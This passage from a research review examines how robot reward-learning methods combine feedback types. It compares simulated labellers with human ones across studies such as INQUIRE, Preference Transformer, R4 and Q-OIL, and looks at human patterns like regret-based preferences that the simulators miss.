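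An oracle, rather than people, answered all the questions in four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. INQUIRE learned better on average than DemPref and than systems restricted to one feedback type. Its advantage was clearest when every question began from the same situation, because an oracle that makes no mistakes will then give nearly the same demonstration each time.

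The comparison with DemPref doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the feedback type. DemPref selected its comparisons by volume removal, while INQUIRE used information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues had already found to be better. A fairer baseline would have collected demonstrations first and then selected comparisons by information gain.

INQUIRE often behaved much like DemPref. In the three tasks that allowed demonstrations, it asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though it asked for a few more demonstrations in the spacecraft task. This is expected given the results on informativeness, because INQUIRE assumes people are highly reliable. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend using a separate value of β for each feedback type in future work.

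INQUIRE can also take the person's effort into account, which β does not measure. In one version, the researchers gave demonstrations an effort score of 20, corrections 15, comparisons 10 and ratings 5, then divided the expected information by the logarithm of the score. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration needs to provide only 1.9 times as much information as a rating to be the better choice, even though its effort score is four times as high.

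These costs were illustrative, but Merker and colleagues have since measured one kind of effort with real people. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 on average, while a separate group rated that of demonstrations in which they moved the robot's arm by hand at 31.7 (p = 0.002). Each group had only 12 people, and physical demand is just one part of effort, since a comparison can still require a lot of thought.

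*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), a follow-up to INQUIRE, had 11 people teach the spacecraft and pizza tasks, answering 10 questions in each session. The system chose among all four feedback types during the session. But the study compared two ways of representing the reward, and both versions chose their questions in the same way, so it can't show whether choosing among types works better with people than a fixed order or a single type.

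The system again assumed a β of 20. In the spacecraft task, one version improved quickly and then got worse as participants answered more questions, mostly comparisons. The system may have been overconfident in their answers, but the decline could also have come from the stored set of 2,200 paths to which Callaghan had limited the system to save time. Performance also dropped in simulation when the system used this set. The study therefore doesn't establish how much of the decline was due to human error.

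### Recent work still relies on simulated reliability

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a separate β for each feedback type with real users and then tested whether using those values improved learning. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) provides a suitable interface for collecting several types of feedback, and suggests that β may depend on the task, the feedback type, the user and the stage of training. If so, a single calibration session may not be enough, since people get better with practice and worse as they tire.

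In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) used simulation to study what happens when a system misjudges the reliability of one feedback type among several. They combined comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop commands in a single model, which needs no hand-set weights but still requires an assumption about how noisy each type is. They then made the simulated feedback noisier than assumed.

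In two grid worlds, the system kept at least 90% of its normal performance when it misjudged the reliability of comparisons, ratings or stop commands. When it misjudged demonstrations, performance fell to 38% of normal in one world and 50% in the other, even though the system had received only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop commands. This is probably because the model treats every step of a demonstration as a separate choice, so the error from an overestimated β is repeated at each step. If so, demonstrations are the most important type to calibrate, and Ghosal and colleagues' study also suggests this. But all the feedback in the grid worlds was synthetic, and Baur and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

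Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β for each answer instead of each feedback type in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They trained language models on comparisons between a correct answer and one that reflects a common reasoning error. A second language model estimated the probability that a given choice was biased, and the system lowered β when this probability was high. The simulated labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four, but the trained models favoured biased answers significantly less often than models trained without the adjustment.

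A single β per feedback type couldn't have achieved this, because it would have weakened correct and incorrect labels equally and left the biased labels in the majority. But the method depends on a judge that can identify biased answers, so some of the improvement may come from information the judge already had about the right answers rather than from better use of the human feedback. Horter and colleagues also used only one feedback type and did not measure how reliable any real users were.

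In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) choose among several feedback types based on each type's expected information, its cost and the chance that the person will respond. But their method assumes that any response is accurate, and they tested it only in simulation.

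## How closely do simulated and human feedback agree, and do they rank methods alike?

Most studies that set human and simulated feedback side by side use a single feedback type, usually comparisons. None of these tests whether a combination of feedback types that performs best in simulation also performs best with people, so they offer only indirect evidence about fusion. But they do test an assumption behind every simulation-only result, that replacing people with a program doesn't change which method performs best.

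Simulated labels can differ from human labels on many individual clips and still rank the same method first. Several studies measure how often the two kinds of label match, or how well a robot behaves after learning from each. Few test several methods with both kinds and check whether the methods rank in the same order.

### Fifty people per pair of clips

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made the most thorough comparison of simulated and human labels. They taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using ten rounds of comparisons per task. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. Each person could prefer either clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. More than 2,000 people took part.

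In each of ten rounds, the reward network learned from 100 of the labelled pairs, for a total of 1,000 per task. A second set of policies learned from an oracle's labels. After the tenth round, at training step 190,000, both sets of policies kept training on their learned rewards until step 500,000.

Each score below is a policy's return divided by that of a reference policy trained on the true reward, so 1 means the two did equally well.

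| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels gave better results than the oracle's on all three tasks at first, but worse on all three at the end. The early score of 1.01 doesn't mean the robot could run, because the reference policy had also only just started training.

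The first-round figures are the cleanest comparison because both labellers judged the same pairs. In later rounds, each policy produced its own clips, so a small difference in one round could affect what the labellers saw in the next.

The scoring also favours the oracle, because its answers come from the same reward that determines the score. People had only a written description of the task. The policy they taught to walk ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground at once, so they may have had a looser idea of walking than the task's designers. Some of the late gap could therefore come from people teaching a different goal rather than teaching less well. But this can't explain the early result, where people did better even when scored on the oracle's reward.

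### Why a fixed error rate can't reproduce the reversal

B-Pref's "mistaken" teacher flips 10% of the oracle's answers. This adds no information, so the teacher should normally do worse than the oracle in every round. A higher or lower error rate changes only how much worse it does. Metz and colleagues did find that injected noise sometimes improved the final agent, but a constant error rate still doesn't explain why people would start ahead of the oracle and finish behind it.

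Metcalf and colleagues think that ties explain the early advantage. In the first round, the robot mostly moves aimlessly, and people often called two clips equally good. The oracle never did, because two totals are almost never exactly the same. It gives the same label whether a clip leads by a hundredth of a point or by ten points, so the reward network is trained to score even nearly equal clips differently. A simulator with an equality threshold, such as B-Pref's "equal" teacher, might reproduce this part of the result.

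The late disadvantage is harder to explain. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labelling becomes more difficult for people as the robot gets close to the target behaviour. But people's agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), rose during training from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the clips had simply become harder to tell apart, agreement should have fallen.

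Careless mistakes are also an unlikely cause, because a majority vote removes most of them. If each of 50 people independently had a 30% chance of picking the worse clip, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. It seems more likely that people shared a systematic bias relative to the ground-truth reward function.

Selecting the pairs on which people agreed most didn't help much either. After the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave lower scores than training on 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), but slightly higher for running (1.08 against 1.01). The 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

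The rate at which human and oracle labels matched did not predict performance well. In the first round, they matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Running had the lowest match rate but also the smallest difference in score. Every human tie counts as a mismatch, so people and the oracle preferred opposite clips less often than these rates suggest.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are still useful for developing methods and running ablations, and that findings from them are likely to carry over to people until the final round of feedback. They advise measuring the quality of any human labels used. This is reasonable, but the study used only one learning algorithm. It shows when synthetic labels can replace human ones, but not whether two algorithms would rank in the same order under both.

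The late gap between people and the oracle matters for fusion strategies that start with demonstrations and save comparisons for fine-tuning, the order Jeon and colleagues found in simulation. Fine-tuning involves comparing behaviours that are already nearly right. People did worst relative to the oracle on these comparisons in this experiment, so simulations may overestimate how much comparisons add at that stage.

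### Three reward models and two kinds of labeller

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared three ways of learning a reward from comparisons, and ran all three with both human and scripted labels. A scripted teacher is another name for an oracle. The three reward models differ in how they treat time:

- The standard model scores each moment of a clip separately and adds up the scores.
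- The LSTM model, named after a type of neural network with a memory, scores each moment in the light of what came before.
- Preference Transformer also uses what came before, and learns how much each moment should count toward the person's choice.

The researchers then trained policies on each learned reward, using a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The table shows average scores for three groups of tasks. For the maze and locomotion tasks, a score of 100 equals expert performance. For the robot-arm tasks, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

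| Tasks | Labels | Standard | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the maze and robot-arm tasks, the three models ranked in the same order with scripted and human labels. On locomotion, the LSTM model came first and Preference Transformer second with scripted labels, and human labels reversed that order. Someone using only scripted labels would have chosen the LSTM model for locomotion, although it scored almost 13 points lower than Preference Transformer with human labels.

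The reversal in ranking depends on a single dataset, though. With scripted labels for a one-legged hopping robot, the LSTM model scored 86 and Preference Transformer 39, and both scores varied by about 30 points or more between runs. Preference Transformer did better or about as well on the other three locomotion datasets, and without the hopping robot it would have led by 94 to 85 on average. A few unlucky runs could have caused the reversal.

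The gaps between methods changed more consistently. Both simpler models had lower averages with human labels in all three groups of tasks, while Preference Transformer changed little in the maze and improved on locomotion. Its lead over the LSTM model in the maze grew from 11 points with simulated labels to 25 with human ones. Here the simulation understated the new method's advantage, whereas the usual worry is that it will overstate it.

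Kim and colleagues found that human and scripted labels often differ, and they warn that evaluation with scripted teachers can be misleading. In one example, which shows a four-legged robot in a maze, the script gives the higher rank to a clip in which the robot is closer to the goal but has flipped onto its back. The human prefers the clip in which the robot is still upright.

The human labeller and the script followed different rules, because the labelling instructions said to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal. Their disagreement is therefore not human error, and it reflects spontaneous human judgement only partly. The labellers were the researchers. They couldn't easily have favoured their own model through individual labels, because all three models learned from the same randomly selected pairs. But their labels are probably cleaner than most users' would be,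 because they know robotics well and followed a detailed rule.

### When error-free labels make a method worse

The effect of changing the labeller can also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) propose DPPO in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. This method trains the policy to act more like the clips people preferred and less like the ones they rejected, without learning a reward function. The researchers compared it with Preference Transformer, which they paired with two standard training algorithms, IQL and CQL.

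With human labels, the average scores on six locomotion datasets were 78.8 for DPPO, 67.8 for Preference Transformer with IQL, and 62.2 for Preference Transformer with CQL. DPPO also scored highest with scripted labels. The IQL version scored about the same with both kinds of labels, but the CQL version scored much lower with scripted ones.

Both versions of Preference Transformer learn rewards in the same way, so the labels affected them differently because of how each version used those rewards. A simulation-only study would have made CQL look like a much worse choice than it was with human labels. Human labels can also sometimes produce better results than error-free ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, the simpler models did better with scripted labels than with human labels, while Preference Transformer with CQL did better with human labels, so no single correction could turn simulated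 scores into human ones.

These human labels also came from researchers. An and colleagues reused some of Kim and colleagues' labels and produced the rest themselves, following similar written rules.

An and colleagues left out the maze tasks because of a bug in the benchmark. The recorded data was based on a new random goal in each attempt, but the test environment always used the same goal. When they corrected this, the average score of IQL fell from about 61 to 7, even though it was learning from the true reward. Kim and colleagues used IQL on these maze tasks, so Preference Transformer's large lead there is weaker evidence than it looks.

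### Crowd labels and a reward that people don't share

Labels from a few researchers don't show what happens with ordinary users. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform for collecting feedback from crowds and used it to produce 30 labelled datasets covering more than 15 million steps of behaviour. They argue that research should move from scripted teachers to human ones, because unbiased expert feedback is rare in practice and crowd workers can be unreliable or confused. Policies trained on the filtered labels were competitive with policies trained on carefully designed reward functions.

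The platform accepts five feedback types: comparisons, comparisons on separate attributes such as speed, ratings, boxes drawn around important objects, and markers for key moments. This makes it one of the few tools that researchers could use to test combining feedback types with a crowd. For methods that use comparisons, researchers can also use the datasets to check against human labels without recruiting participants.

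*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses an oracle in its main experiments and crowd labels from Uni-RLHF in an additional one. The paper cautions that pooled labels may contain several conflicting preferences, which its algorithms may struggle to capture because they assume a single annotator. This problem doesn't arise with an oracle that has one reward function.

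Human labels can also contradict the reward function more often than they agree with it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% of human labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the ground-truth reward. In both datasets, a robot hand manipulates a pen. To test how such labels affect learning, the researchers flipped labels at random on other tasks. Every method performed worse as the flip rate approached 50%, and the paper concludes that poor labels were the main limit on its results with the pen.

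Random flipping is a questionable model of these labels, however. Someone who guessed every answer would contradict the reward 50% of the time. A true rate above that would mean that people consistently preferred something the reward penalises, and a learner would match the reward better if it reversed every label. The excess may also be due to chance, because An and colleagues' pen datasets contain 100 labels each, and guessing would produce a rate of 55% or more in about one in five datasets of that size.

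Evidence from drone flying suggests that the reward function itself can be at fault when simulated and human feedback disagree. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), one person compared 1,000 pairs of attempts at a powerloop, a vertical loop in the air. Excluding ties, their choices matched a hand-designed reward function on only 60.7% of pairs. Yet a policy trained on the person's labels flew the loop in simulation and on a real drone. The paper attributes the disagreement to the reward function missing much of what an observer values in the manoeuvre, rather than to careless labelling.

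B-Pref's mistaken teacher would need an error rate of 39% to match that level of disagreement. Its errors would be random, whereas at least some of the drone labeller's "errors" seem to have been useful information. Fitting a simulator's error rate to a person's observed disagreement with a reward can therefore make the simulated person far less informative than the real one.

### A small gap for ratings

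The comparison between simulated and human feedback has been more favourable for ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) tested a method called R4 with both simulated and human ratings. They cite a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors.

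R4 takes one clip from each rating level, ranks these clips by predicted total reward, and adjusts the reward function until the ranks match the ratings. RbRL, an older method, assigns each rating a fixed band of predicted reward and moves each clip's predicted reward toward the middle of its band. In simulation, a program rated clips by dividing their true total rewards into bands, with an equal number of clips at each level. On each of the three tasks in this part of the study, R4 learned faster than RbRL or reached a higher final return (p < 0.03).

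Eight people then rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both. Their ratings looked quite different from the program's. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. Some levels contained a single clip, and people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

R4 still outperformed RbRL with human ratings. For the hopping robot, its average return was 1,410, compared with 724 for RbRL. For the arm, where returns are negative, it was −27.7, compared with −44.6 (p < 0.006 for both). The arm task was also one of the three in the simulation, and R4 outperformed RbRL there too. R4 did only slightly worse on this task with human ratings than with simulated ones.

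Kharyal and colleagues show that when ratings contain random errors, R4 fits the average rating that each clip would receive. It therefore learns the correct order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, which may explain why it tolerates messy ratings. Averaging protects against inconsistent raters, but not against raters who share a preference for the wrong behaviour.

Participants had little chance to show such a preference in the study. They received instructions on which behaviours were good and in what order. For the hopping robot, falling over immediately was the worst and several hops in a row were the best. Participants could also skip any clip they felt unsure about, and seven of the eight had a background in computing. The small gap is therefore good evidence about people who rate by a standard they are given, but much weaker evidence about people who use their own.

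In simulation, R4 also did well against three methods that learn from comparisons. The human participants gave no comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings are the better feedback type for people.

### Six methods under human supervision

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a simulator ranks methods as people do. It studies interventions, in which a person watches a robot learn and takes over the controls when it gets into trouble. An intervention both signals that something is going wrong and briefly demonstrates what to do about it, so this study is closer to fusion than the ones on comparisons or ratings.

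A simulated supervisor needs a rule for when to take over and another for what to do next. To design these rules, the researchers recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The participants tended to take over after the robot had made little progress for a while or had regressed, and didn't seem to react to single bad actions. 30% of their corrections left the robot further from its goal.

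The researchers then built three simulators that differ in when they intervene:

| Simulator | When it takes over | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress-based | Recent progress has been poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Action-based | The robot's current action is a bad one | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | At random, as often as people did | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Precision is the share of a simulator's predicted interventions that match a real one, and recall is the share of real interventions that the simulator predicts. The progress-based simulator scored highest on both measures, but more than four in five of its predicted interventions matched no real one.

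This simulator compares the robot's estimated prospects of success with the estimate from nine steps earlier. The threshold that best fitted the human data was negative (−0.158), so the simulator responds mainly when prospects have clearly worsened, not when they have merely stopped improving.

For the ranking, four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, for a total of 48 runs:

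- **Q-OIL**, the new method, gives the robot a bonus reward for the steps in which a person was in control, and also trains it to imitate those steps. It keeps the bonus from spreading to the mistakes that led to the intervention.
- **Q-OIL without imitation** uses only the bonus.
- **BC+RL** uses imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning, without the bonus.
- **HG-DAgger** only imitates the corrections.
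- **HIL** adds the corrections to the robot's ordinary training data.
- **RLIF** penalises whatever the robot did just before the person took over.

Q-OIL had the highest success rate with human supervisors. The researchers repeated the evaluation with three simulators and ranked the methods by final success rate. Only the progress-based simulator produced the same order as the humans. HIL did better under the random simulator and HG-DAgger did better under the action-based one, so the choice of simulator could have changed which existing method looked strongest.

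### What a perfect rank correlation means

The study measures agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For each method, take the difference d between its place in one ranking and its place in the other. With n methods,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

For six methods, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. Identical rankings have a ρ of 1, and exactly opposite ones have a ρ of −1. If two neighbours swap places, each moves by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. If the best and worst methods swap places and the other four stay where they are, Σd² is 50 and ρ is −0.43.

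The progress-based simulator ranked the six methods in the same order as the human ranking (ρ = 1). This is unlikely to be pure luck, because six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so a random order would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching.

But matching the exact order may be easier than that figure suggests, because some methods are closely related or performed about equally badly. BC+RL is the same as Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn within the training time under human supervision, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. Suppose the six methods formed three pairs of nearly equal methods. A simulator that ordered the pairs correctly and guessed within each pair would match the full human ranking one time in eight, and its ρ would never be lower than 0.83.

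The human ranking is uncertain because it rests on eight runs per method from the same four people, and another four might have ranked some of the methods differently. Rank correlation doesn't account for this uncertainty or for the size of the differences between methods, so a simulator could have a ρ of 1 even if it greatly exaggerated a small advantage.

The researchers had fitted the simulator to human interventions on three tasks, including the two used for the ranking, so the result doesn't show that it would work on an unfamiliar task. However, the rankings matched despite differences between the human and simulated experiments. People used simplified controls, and the robot's starting positions varied less when they supervised it.

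The quality of the simulated corrections matters as well as their timing. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied that quality in another simulation. When the corrections were flawless, most methods reached a high success rate and HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was greatest when the corrections were worst. Researchers using an ideal simulated supervisor could easily have concluded that the choice of method hardly mattered. For the ranking, the team chose a half-trained policy that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time, to match real people, and all three simulators took their corrections from it.

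## What systematic patterns do people show that simulated biases leave out?

Teegavarapu and colleagues based their simulators on recordings of real supervisors, but most simulated humans are not built this way. They make random errors or have a general bias such as myopia or optimism, and a single fixed reward function underlies all their behavior.

Studies of real people have found several patterns that simulated biases leave out. People may demonstrate one behaviour and prefer another, judge a clip by more than the reward it contains, or leave some of their wishes out of a demonstration. They also have their own teaching strategies and react to what a robot's questions seem to reveal. Some of these patterns are well supported, while others are partly guesswork.

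### People who don't want to be driven the way they drive

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile simulated track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. The students returned another day as passengers and rated four automated cars. One car replayed the student's own driving, one drove aggressively, one drove defensively, and one copied another participant. None of the students knew that their own driving was among the four. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out the wobble from the oversensitive steering wheel.

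The researchers scored how defensive each driving style was, using measurements such as following distance and speed in turns. Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test tasks.

Most people didn't notice that the driving style they preferred differed from their own. On each task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (r = 0.86), but less with that of their actual style (r = 0.40). One participant said a car had left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own lane change. Asking people whether a robot behaves as they would is therefore a poor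 way to find out whether their demonstrations match their preferences.

The size of the gap is uncertain. It was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, the average choice was more aggressive than participants' own driving, because several had driven more defensively than the defensive car. The overall test also appears to treat about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent. Some of the gap may come from the equipment, since several participants had trouble with the brakes and late braking was scored as aggressive. With only four styles to choose from, participants could show whether they wanted a more defensive or more aggressive car, but not how much more.

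Trust may also matter. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a study by Nojoumian and Craig in which people who at least somewhat trusted self-driving technology, unlike other participants, wanted a car that matched their own driving. Their aggressiveness scores for their own driving and for the driving they wanted from the car did not differ significantly. If distrust causes part of the gap between how people drive and how they want the car to drive, the gap could shrink as they get used to the car. A simulator with a fixed difference between demonstrations and preferences would miss that change.

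### Judging a clip by where it leads

Simulated humans usually compare two clips by adding up the reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where each clip starts and ends.

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm loses 1 point per step until it delivers the cup, and the goal is six steps away. In clip A the arm takes two steps toward the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a simulated human who adds up rewards picks A half the time, whereas most people would surely pick A every time.

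Knox and colleagues model this with the regret of a clip, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. (Elsewhere in this field, regret usually measures the cost of following a learned reward.) When nothing in the task is random,

regret of a clip = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that perfect behaviour would earn from that point on. Clip A has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and clip B has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Someone who chooses by regret with β = 1 picks A 98% of the time.

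The two rules can also rank the same two clips in opposite orders. In another example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding toward a wall, and the other shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, but the second has the lower regret.

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught online participants to steer a delivery van around a grid. They explained the rewards as money, with $50 for reaching the destination, −$50 for hitting a sheep, and small costs for different road surfaces. Participants then compared pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

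Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more (p < 0.0001). Regret also predicted their choices better overall, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. But these losses are fairly close, equivalent to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Part of the reason is that participants could answer "same", and no model of this kind can do better than guessing on those answers. Even so, a simulator that follows the regret rule would only roughly approximate these participants.

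Using the wrong rule mainly meant that the learner needed more data. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 90. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the total-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the total-reward model did worse than driving at random.

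Total reward also leaves an ambiguity that more data can't resolve. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two clips of the same length equally, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But the arm now earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so it does best by never delivering the coffee. Preferences based on regret would change, because the best behaviour has changed.

Methods based on total reward work surprisingly well despite these problems. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. When people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by total reward, it learns how much worse each action is than the best one available and treats these numbers as rewards. If the numbers are exact, the best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the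 robot still behaves optimally.

Estimation errors can break this. If they make a loop of actions seem to earn a positive total, the robot scores higher by repeating the loop than by finishing the task. The 2023 paper concludes that the wrong assumption does little harm once this kind of error is dealt with, though picking the highest-scoring action directly is simpler and works better. However, a program that followed the regret rule generated all the preferences in these experiments, so the evidence for this conclusion comes from simulated humans.

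It also covers only comparisons. The mistake could matter more in a system that combines feedback types. A step toward the goal has a true reward of −1, but regret-based comparisons teach the learner to score it 0. If ratings of total reward train the same network, they move that score toward −1 while the comparisons move it toward 0, even though the person has been perfectly consistent. Neither paper tests this. DemPref and similar methods should be less affected, because total reward and regret rank two paths the same way when both start in the same place and run to the end of the task. The risk is greater for methods that use short clips, such as those for Atari.

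### Wishes that don't show up in a demonstration

Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues describe this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × Φᵢ)

Here Φᵢ is the path's total for feature i, wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. Only the product of βᵢ and wᵢ affects the demonstration, so a person who cares about the laptop but isn't thinking about it (w = 1, β = 0) behaves exactly like one who is thinking about it but doesn't care (w = 0, β = 1).

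More demonstrations of the same kind make the learner more certain that the laptop doesn't matter. Lowering β for demonstrations as a whole, as Ghosal and colleagues did for clumsy demonstrators, only partly solves this. It weakens the evidence about the laptop and the evidence about the cup's angle equally, even though the person controlled the angle well.

The user study with 12 people shows that when people focus on one feature, they can pay less attention to others. Each person gave demonstrations on two tasks per condition, which made 24 cases in each condition. After the robot named the feature it was unsure about, participants said they had emphasised it in 23 of the 24 cases, and in 12 of those they emphasised nothing else. Their demonstrations also became more variable on the features the robot hadn't named. This helps explain why the extra demonstrations made the learned reward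 worse when the learner treated them as equally reliable for every feature.

Watching the robot's current attempt was a poor substitute for being told which features it had already learned. In 9 of 24 cases, participants who had watched the attempt emphasised only those features, compared with 4 cases when participants had no guidance.

The study doesn't show how often people leave features out when nobody prompts them. The researchers combined everyone's demonstrations with the same fixed initial set, and they chose which feature to leave out of that set. They also reminded participants of all four objectives before each condition, so people using their own robot at home might well forget more.

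Simulated versions of this pattern usually set βᵢ to zero, as if the person ignored the feature completely. Merker and colleagues point out that real people may only give it less priority. In their simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, when the robot wrongly diagnosed the person as neglecting a feature, it discarded good information and needed several comparisons to recover. The robot received the correct diagnosis in the user study, so it is unknown how much this mistake would affect learning with real people.

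### Teaching strategies

A task often has several equally good solutions, and a teacher has to decide which to encourage. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) asked ten graduate students to approve or disapprove of an agent's moves on two small maps. The two best routes were equivalent on one map, but on the other, one of the best routes ran alongside pits.

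In interviews afterwards, nobody reported a preference between the equivalent routes. On the map with pits, six people said they had favoured the safer route and four said they had no preference. Both routes on that map earn the same reward when the agent makes no mistakes, so an oracle that compares finished runs would rate them equally. The six were thinking about what might happen if the agent slipped while it was still learning.

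The researchers then simulated several teaching strategies. On the map with pits, the agent learned more slowly from a teacher who approved of every optimal route than from one who insisted on a single route, even when that route was the risky one. The agent's average reward was significantly below optimal until episode 177 with the first teacher and episode 109 with the second. On a larger map with wide corridors and many good routes, the agent learned most slowly when the teacher insisted on one path. A simulation with only one kind of teacher could therefore misrepresent how fast a method learns.

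Sahni and colleagues followed up earlier experiments with the game Pac-Man, in which feedback from people trained agents better than a simulated teacher did. The earlier researchers suggested that people approve of any strategy that looks good, while the simulated teacher recognised only one. This is plausible for Pac-Man, but nobody had tested it, and the results with the pits show that approving of everything isn't always an advantage. The evidence about people's strategies is also thin, because it consists of what ten students said in interviews, and the paper has no analysis of whether their feedback matched what they said.

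### What people read into a robot's questions

People also learn about the robot from the questions it asks. Suppose a robot is sure where to stack the dishes but unsure how high to carry them. It may still ask about two paths that differ in both respects, because the answer is informative. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) argues that a person who sees this question will wrongly conclude that the robot hasn't learned to stack.

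In an online survey, 50 people watched short series of questions and judged what the robot had learned. They recognised which preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001). But the robot had chosen these questions to make its knowledge as clear as possible, so the survey doesn't show that people interpret ordinary questions correctly.

In a later test, ten people taught a real robot arm using two sets of questions. The first set maximised information gain, and the second also aimed to reveal what the robot knew. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the second set, participants realised that the robot had learned everything except which cup to pick up. With the first set, they were unsure about everything, including preferences that the robot had learned.

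The same people then taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready, up to a limit of 12 questions. It was usually ready after two to four. Participants stopped after about six of the revealing questions, but with the standard questions they never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. One participant changed their preferences several times, so the researchers couldn't say when that person's robot was ready, a problem that doesn't arise with simulated humans whose weights are fixed.

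The method influenced how much feedback people gave, which matters when comparing methods. In simulations where every user answered 20 questions, the two methods learned at about the same rate. These simulations did not show that people needed about half as many questions with one of the methods.

Habibian and colleagues did not test whether people's beliefs about the robot also change their answers. Their simulated humans choose the path they prefer, regardless of any belief about what the robot knows. Some real participants said they were confused when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. The researchers expected them to choose based on whichever mattered more. But someone who thinks the robot has already learned stacking might choose based only on height, and the learner would then misinterpret the choice.

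### What researchers have measured in people

For each pattern, the studies leave an important part untested:

| Pattern | Measured in people | Still conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrating one thing and preferring another | 15 students tended to prefer more defensive driving than their own | Whether the gap is similar in other tasks, such as moving a robot arm |
| Judging clips by regret | It predicted 50 people's choices better than total reward | Whether people prefer a good decision with a bad outcome to a lucky mistake, since the van task involved no chance |
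| Leaving features out | Naming one feature made demonstrations more variable on the others | How often people leave features out without prompting |
| Favouring one good solution | 6 of 10 students said they preferred the safer route | Whether such strategies explain why people sometimes teach better than simulated teachers |
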